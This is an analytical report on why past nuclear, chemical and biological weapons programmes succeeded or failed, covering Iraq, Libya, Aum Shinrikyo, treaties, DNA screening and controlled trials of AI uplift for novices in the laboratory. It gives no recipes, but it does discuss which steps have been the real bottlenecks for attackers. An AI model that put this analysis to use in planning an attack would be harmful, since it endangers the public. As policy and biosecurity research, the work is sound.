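Iraq's programme had money, foreign equipment and a determined dictator. It began in earnest after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Saddam Hussein released his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest to lead the project, and it went well for a few years. Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. According to Hymans, Kamel set scientists against one another, made them repeat finished work and demanded abrupt changes of method.

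In 1987 Kamel asked the head of one Iraqi team how long it would take to get the first enrichment machine running. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first test. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent ten years and about $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

Hymans attributes the slowdown in nuclear programmes to rulers who govern by fear and favouritism. Nuclear research depends on large numbers of specialists who cooperate and report problems honestly. Under such rulers, specialists hide problems and shift blame, and pushing them harder makes matters worse. He argues that wealth matters less, since China built a bomb during and after a famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

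The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2016) agrees that Saddam weakened the institutions he needed, but thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans calls the idea that Iraq was close a myth, though he says a motivated professional team could probably have built a bomb within a couple of years using the equipment inspectors later found. They disagree about whether bad management would have stopped Iraq altogether or only delayed it, and the war makes it impossible to know.

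North Korea suggests it is safer to conclude that poor management delays a nuclear weapons programme than that it stops one. Hymans points out that the country's first test, in 2006, largely failed and that its second did not work properly either. But North Korea is as authoritarian as Iraq was, and SIPRI now estimates that it has about 60 warheads. Hymans's theory is also hard to test because historians usually judge a programme's management after they know how it ended.

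### Libya: a catalogue without a workforce

Libya is the best historical test of what outside help can do. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya bought everything the network offered, both information and equipment. According to an American government report that Hymans quotes, it had trouble with the parts it bought and could not "put them together and make them work". After Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

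Braut-Hegghammer traces Libya's failure to build nuclear weapons to the way Gaddafi ruled. He had dismantled most state institutions to protect his own power, which left nobody able to plan a complex project or check its progress. Libyan scientists worked on enrichment throughout the 1980s and achieved nothing. A leader in this position may also be told that a project is going well when it is failing.

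Iraq and Libya both failed before they had enough fissile material for a bomb, so poor organisation was more the cause of their failure to get the material than a separate obstacle. A few talented people can design a bomb, but producing the material takes good organisation because an enrichment plant needs a large workforce that performs reliably for years.

### South Africa: a bomb built and given up

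South Africa completed every technical stage of building nuclear weapons. It began building its own enrichment plant in 1971, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), and eventually made six weapons. American intelligence knew about the programme and could follow it in some detail, as Mackenzie and Spinardi note, but this did not stop it. Detection constrains a government only if other countries act on what they find and the government cares about their response.

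President F. W. de Klerk ordered a halt to South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in 1989. The country dismantled its weapons in 1990–91 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991, but de Klerk did not admit until 1993 that they had existed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones*. South Africa gave up the bomb because its government decided it no longer wanted one, not because it lacked the knowledge, material or organisation.

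### Counting the material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, addresses both political will and access to material. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations (2026). States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. The recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

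Inspectors cannot examine what a country's physicists know, but they can measure uranium and plutonium. The IAEA compares the work to auditing a bank. For each site, the amount on hand should satisfy a simple equation:

expected stock = opening stock + material received or produced − material sent out

Inspectors compare the result with the operator's records and their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. This works because a state cannot copy uranium the way it can copy a document. AI chips share this property, and people who want to regulate them hope to use it in a similar way.

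Accounting for nuclear material raises the chance that other governments will learn of a diversion in time to respond, though diversion remains possible. A large civilian nuclear programme can even make a secret weapons effort harder. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that such a programme attracts scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions, and that these effects offset the technical skills it provides.

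The system has failed in several ways. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq was a member, and inspectors visited it regularly, but they checked only the material it had declared. They discovered the extent of its secret nuclear work after the Gulf War.

Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. It requires states that accept it to declare much more about their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places, as *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* explains. Of the 190 states where the IAEA worked in 2024, 137 had both this protocol and a full inspection agreement. For 2025, the agency could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on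 Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The strongest assurance therefore covers fewer than half of the world's states, though the agency is not accusing those it is still evaluating.

Hymans doubts that the treaty explains most of the slowdown in weapons programmes, because export controls and inspections became formidable only in the 1990s, about 20 years after programmes had begun to take longer. This timing is a good reason not to give inspectors all the credit, but it is weaker evidence about the treaty's effect on the many governments that never started a programme.

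Iran is the most serious current failure. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and its nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told member states in June that the agency therefore no longer knows what has happened to the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). In October he saw no sign that Iran had repaired the damaged plants (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

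Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started, but never could. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attacks destroyed much of Iran's capacity to make more nuclear material, but they also left the outside world without knowledge of the material Iran already had. Four Western governments were still pressing for access on 19 November, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

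The dispute has also affected the treaty's review conference. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the May 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, after the United States and Iran disagreed over wording about Iran's conduct. The treaty remains in force, but inspections depend on governments choosing to cooperate.

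### Groups without a country

No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon or obtained enough fissile material for one. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both showed interest in the 1990s, but neither is known to have come close. Other attempts may have stayed secret, and two or three failures are too few to show how hard the task is.

A group could not realistically make fissile material, because it would need a large plant, a skilled workforce and years without interference from any government. It would have to steal the material, buy it or receive it from a state. Selden, from the Nth Country Experiment, later judged that terrorists could "certainly" build a weapon, but only if they had great technical skill and a lot of resources. The difficulty of building a weapon once a group has the material is disputed, so it is risky to count on the group failing at that stage. The main protection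 is to guard existing stocks.

The main obstacle for a group is getting fissile material. Most states that could build a bomb have chosen not to, and inspections and the threat of sanctions reinforce that choice. For a state determined to build one, the main obstacle is also fissile material, and whether it can produce any depends largely on how well it organises the work.

### What better information alone could change

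Design information would add little to a state's chances of acquiring a nuclear weapon, since capable physicists could already design one without secret information in 1967. If a state had a 90% chance of designing a working weapon and a 5% chance of producing the fissile material, a perfect design manual would raise its overall chance only from 4.5% to 5%.

A group might gain proportionally more from AI advice than a state would, because it starts with less skill. If a group had one chance in 1,000 of getting material and a 20% chance of then making a weapon, advice that raised the 20% to 40% would double its overall chance, from one in 5,000 to one in 2,500. The difficulty of getting material would still stop almost every attempt. But if stolen material became easier to find, the same advice would become much more dangerous.

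Information could also help a state produce the fissile material, for example by solving problems in a plant that its own engineers cannot solve. The historical evidence is mixed. Libya received both information and machinery but failed to build a weapon, while Pakistan and North Korea benefited from foreign technology and succeeded. Outside help seems to be most useful to organisations that are already able to use it.

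A government also needs people who can judge the advice it receives. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón of Argentina recruited an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, to run his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he realised his mistake only after the claim was ridiculed abroad. An AI adviser that could watch the work, spot errors and answer questions might replace some of the experience that Perón's government lacked. It could not supply uranium, build a plant unnoticed or make frightened officials tell a dictator the truth.

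## What has stopped states and groups from acquiring chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons need nothing as scarce as weapons-grade uranium. Companies make and trade many of the ingredients of chemical weapons for ordinary purposes, and most of the pathogens that governments have turned into weapons occur in nature. Inspectors also can't account for pathogens by quantity, as they do for nuclear material, because a laboratory that gave up all but a trace of a culture could grow it back. The bigger barrier to biological weapons is acquiring the knowledge to make them, according to George Mason University (2024), where the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies past weapons programmes.

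If so, AI might affect biological weapons more than nuclear ones, because AI supplies knowledge. But that depends on what kind of knowledge past programmes lacked.

### What governments managed

Iraq under Saddam Hussein pursued nuclear, biological and chemical weapons at the same time. It never made enough fissile material for a bomb, but it made thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, used them against Iran from 1983, and killed several thousand people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. By the 1991 Gulf War it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but Saddam never used these weapons, and many analysts doubt that they would have worked well. Hussein Kamel, whose threats had badly damaged the nuclear project, also oversaw the chemical and biological programmes. His management did not prevent Iraq from making poison gas, which is industrially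 much easier than enriching uranium.

Iraq had bought much of what it needed for chemical weapons from foreign companies, so in 1985 a group of governments, now called the Australia Group, began coordinating their export controls. Such controls seldom make an ingredient unobtainable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the controls work mainly by forcing a secret programme to buy from scattered sources, which leaves it with equipment and materials that do not fit together. The extra research needed to make them fit then exposes gaps in what its staff know.

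The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, yet it struggled to transfer skills from one site to another. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site required three years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original. Both groups were professionals with the full support of a superpower, although a bureaucracy obsessed with secrecy may have made the transfer harder.

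As with nuclear weapons, most governments have gone without chemical and biological weapons mainly because they chose not to pursue them. Any country with a modern chemical industry could make chemical weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological programme in 1969 partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. States that did build biological weapons seem to have wanted something they could aim at an enemy. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any state programme tried to develop a weapon that threatened humanity's survival, though it warns that deterrence could give an unstable government a reason to want one.

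### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had no such limits on its aims. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, perhaps three times as many in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should bring about. He seems to have taken the last step after the 1990 Japanese elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

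Most of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were awaiting execution. The Japanese authorities had asked them little about biological weapons, because only the cult's chemical weapons had killed anyone.

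Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made large volumes of what it believed were biological weapons and released them around Tokyo, near targets that included the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. The releases apparently harmed nobody. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

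The chemical programme succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 the cult released it in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill the judges in a lawsuit against it, but the wind shifted and the gas killed people in a nearby apartment building instead. On 20 March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The cult was trying to start the apocalypse and had intended to kill far more. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, thinks a conventional bombing of the subway would probably have killed more people than the sarin did.

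Danzig and colleagues attribute the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes largely to skill. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, and the cult could openly buy the equipment it needed. Biological work required more practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the report's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The head of the biological work had trained on viruses rather than bacteria, and his team struggled with contamination. The cult never found a precise way to deliver what either programme made.

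The cult's organisation also hindered its weapons work. Its leaders ran the projects themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cults may be the groups least suited to this work, because paranoia and fantasy impair scientific judgement. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, but they still disrupted the programmes without knowing it. When they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities.

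It is hard to say which single obstacle stopped the cult's biological programme. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain. If it had, it would probably have failed to grow it, infected its own members, or failed to spread it. When several stages each have a very low chance of success, help with only one of them achieves little. Bleek also blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further.

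Danzig's team drew a more worrying lesson from the cult's persistence. Repeated failure did not deter it, and with enough time it found a weapon that worked. According to Fox News' *Study*, the team's rule of thumb was that makers of ordinary bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The figure for biologists seems too short even for the case it comes from, since Aum's biologists had about three years and failed.

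*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how several prominent Americans predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a WMD within five or ten years. This hasn't happened. The Islamic State, which for a time governed territory with universities and industry, made its own chemical weapon and used it in Iraq and Syria, but killed few people with it. Three decades without a catastrophe are some evidence that the task is hard, but the reason could also be that very few groups have seriously tried.

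### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

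The FBI relied on genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask that Ivins was responsible for, on his unexplained late hours in the laboratory, and on his troubled state of mind. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Other people also had access to the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubt that he could have prepared the material without anyone noticing.

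Few of these critics suppose that a beginner did it. If the FBI is right, one person completed every stage alone, which Aum failed to do despite its staff and money. But his employer had already given him training, equipment, material and a respectable reason for having them. The letters are therefore poor evidence of what an outsider could do, though they are better evidence for supervising people who already work with dangerous pathogens. Scientists in a Swiss project on the misuse of research noted that the letters were the only large-scale misuse of this kind so far, even though many of the tools had been available for years.

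### The case for tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who both studied the American and Soviet programmes, argue that analysts overrate materials and written information and underrate tacit knowledge. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but has not. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Collective knowledge is spread across a team of people with different specialities, and no one member has all of it.

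An AI model that is trained on enough text and can answer questions may supply much of the weak tacit knowledge. It cannot practise for the user, and it is not obvious how it would replace a team that has worked together for years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong, and that even correct instructions need adapting to local conditions. She also thinks secrecy prevents learning, because people in a hidden programme cannot consult outsiders freely and managers who fear discovery tend to keep staff apart.

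Jefferson and colleagues wrote about an earlier scare over synthetic biology, the effort to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye had called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues replied that aircraft consist of standard, well-understood parts, yet members of the public cannot build an airliner. They also cited studies of iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One student had hoped to learn laboratory work but gave that up after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them.

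This evidence is old. The iGEM observations date from around 2010, when many of the standard parts did not work reliably, and the Soviet cases are older. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge but not all.

### The case against relying on it

In October 2026, SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others, 2026), which directly challenges the idea that all laboratory skills form a single high barrier. The paper ranks skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a written procedure reliably takes weeks to months, learning to adapt it to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure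 that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest routes to harm do not need it. They also cite iGEM, but to support the opposite conclusion, noting that about 7,500 students compete each year and that even high-schoolers become competent quickly. The two readings are compatible. Many young people do learn these skills, but mostly in institutions that teach them, and a student with an experienced supervisor is better placed to learn than a conspirator who has to hide.

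The disagreement is therefore mainly about which skills a dangerous outcome requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts everything from choosing an agent to production, storage and delivery, and argues that a pathogen in a laboratory is not yet a weapon. Her evidence comes largely from governments that wanted dependable weapons for an army, and a group that did not care about reliability might need less skill. Jia and colleagues concentrate on producing pathogens in a laboratory, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. That experience is good evidence of how people learn the techniques but weaker evidence about the later stages. Aum failed at those stages too.

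In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further. They argue that words can convey most of what a technical project needs, and that safety assessments which treat tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case is a strong counterexample to the idea that such work always needs a team, but he was doing chemistry, and Aum also succeeded at chemistry while failing at biology. Researchers have now run controlled trials in which beginners try harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI, and such trials can settle part of this argument.

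Falling costs are a separate worry. The price of made-to-order DNA has dropped roughly a hundredfold since 2000, and companies will now do work that once required a specialist in the customer's own laboratory, so customers can benefit from tacit knowledge they don't have. Lower prices matter less where money was not the obstacle, as with Aum Shinrikyo. But they also let more people try, which may make it more likely that someone succeeds.

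### Many weak actors or a few capable ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to compare numerous amateurs with a handful of powerful organisations. An actor has to pass N steps to get from intention to a biological event. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. The number of actors follows a power law, which means that the weak are very common and the powerful very rare. At any level of power,

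expected successes = number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^N

To illustrate how the two factors work against each other, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 5% chance of success at every step, and ten capable actors each have an 80% chance.

| Steps required | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, capable actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 8 | 98% |
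| 2 | 25 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5.1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 3.3 | 0.1% |

If the process has many steps, the culprit is probably one of the few highly capable actors, but if it has few steps, the culprit is probably one of the far more numerous less capable ones. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion using smoother curves, and also finds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most.

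In the model's three-step case, doubling weak actors' chances at one step would double their expected successes, to 2.5. Doubling their chances at all three would multiply their expected successes by eight, to 10, and put them ahead of the capable actors. An AI tool that helped a little with every step could therefore matter more than one that helped a great deal with a single step, which is a reason to test for small gains across all the steps.

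Nobody has measured the number of actors at each level of power or the shape of the curve, so the model cannot be used to work out how many steps are enough for safety. It also assumes that every actor is willing to attack, but governments, the most capable actors, have territory to lose and populations that a disease could reach. Finally, it counts attacks without regard to size, although a powerful actor's attack would probably be much worse.

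These gaps leave room for opposite policies. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II* attributes most of the future risk to the many people who would cause a catastrophe if technology made it easy, and argues for keeping the means away from them. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the model, complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Past cases support Hersman and Nelson, because capable organisations have done nearly all the damage so far. But past cases cannot refute the first view, because it is a forecast about technology that might remove steps.

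### Two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. They must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they hold, and accept inspections of military sites and of commercial factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has several hundred staff to carry out this work. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

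Destroying declared stocks is easier than finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, but kept part of its programme. Britain blames Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none has ever done so. The convention has made large arsenals rare and difficult to keep, but a government can still get a small amount for an assassination.

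The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all biological weapons but has no inspectorate and only a handful of support staff. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. Part of this objection is hard to answer, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a small culture gives inspectors little to count.

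Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants on-site inspections because she thinks they would disrupt a secret programme even if they never detected it, as fear of discovery did in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum. Staff who expect visitors stop work, move equipment and destroy documents and stocks, and living material does not tolerate such interruptions well. However, Iraq hid its biological programme from United Nations inspectors for four years after the Gulf War, even though the inspectors had far stronger powers than any treaty is likely to give.

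In September 2025 President Donald Trump announced an American effort to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention using AI. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI could search genetic data for signs of engineered organisms. This might help governments decide where to look, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. For groups, the main legal instrument is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands and leaves enforcement to national governments.

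### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In biology, governments can control materials at one point, when companies make DNA to order. These companies can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND proposed nine safeguards in August 2026, whose aims include disrupting access to materials. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

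Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but at the end of 2025 no federal statute required American companies to do so. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. It did not cover private customers. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty, but it would not bind companies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

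Biology experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 rated mandatory screening highly. They estimated that screening and better-protected AI models would together remove about nine-tenths of the extra epidemic risk from AI that helps non-experts make viruses.

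## Controlled trials: does AI help people past the obstacles?

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had money and equipment but too little practical skill. Researchers use experiments called uplift trials to partly test whether an AI model could have made up for that.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers assign volunteers at random to two groups. One group may use AI models and the internet, and the other may use only the internet. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly, so a large difference in the results probably comes from the AI. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

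risk ratio = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed without it

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

The internet-only group matters because textbooks, research papers and videos already explain a lot of biology. If 30% of people with AI completed a task and 28% managed it with a search engine, the AI added very little. Keeping AI out of the internet-only group is getting harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results and organisers have to block them.

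RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early trials in 2024. Participants worked on plans and written answers but did no laboratory work, and neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from AI. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and the biologists seemed to gain more. RAND's participants used publicly available models, which sometimes refused to help. The models in both trials were far weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

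### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques, but half were studying a biological science, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

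Active Site assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site provided a stocked laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but not how. They had to work out which supplies they needed, and they could try as often as they liked.

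The organisers took unusual care to avoid bias. They publicly registered the main measure of success before the trial began, and registered the analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. The staff who judged the samples did not know who was in which group either. The funders, which included an AI industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over how Active Site designed or ran the trial.

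Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped beginners complete the whole workflow.

Too few people finished for this result to show that AI had no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two participants succeeding by luck could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing or greatly increasing the chance of finishing.

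The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Researchers usually aim for a chance, known as statistical power, of at least 80%.

The individual tasks are more informative, because more people completed them. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, although leaving out those who dropped out makes the two groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the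 last one in joining DNA.

The team then combined all the tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered. The upper limit is probably more useful than the central estimate. It means that the AI of mid-2025 is unlikely to have tripled a beginner's chance of completing a typical task.

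Both groups of beginners named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users' confidence in AI fell, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This is evidence that laboratory skill is not always a high barrier, and it fits Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic techniques quickly. However, the other two core tasks were much harder than the organisers expected.

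The figure of about 5% is not the chance that a beginner could make a dangerous virus, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or hide what they were doing. They also did the tasks separately and never had to use the product of one in the next. The trial covered only the middle of a long process, and Aum also had trouble at the beginning and the end.

### What forecasters had expected

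Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with what happened:

| | Completed all core tasks, internet only | Completed all core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
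| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate because they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was at first. But their forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only about a third, which is close to the factor of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters were better at predicting how many people would finish, but expected AI to double the number.

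The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a modest change is reasonable even though the result was surprising, because the trial had tested only one part of the path to an outbreak and only one generation of models.

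The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with newer AI in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. So the forecasters thought that making people five times as likely to finish would only about double the risk, presumably because other obstacles would remain.

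### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

People initially disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, and others thought the models were not good enough. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, and reported that both explanations are partly right (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

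They looked closely at the task of joining DNA, which begins with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested supplies as having planned correctly, because the right items were among those they asked for. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several items, only some of them correct, and the notebooks show what they actually used:

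| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested any supplies | 60 |
| Had a workable plan in their last attempt | 29 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 |

So 31 people began lab work with a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of those whose plan could have worked, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab. And 17 of the 29 with a workable plan still failed, so a lack of practical skill remained a barrier.

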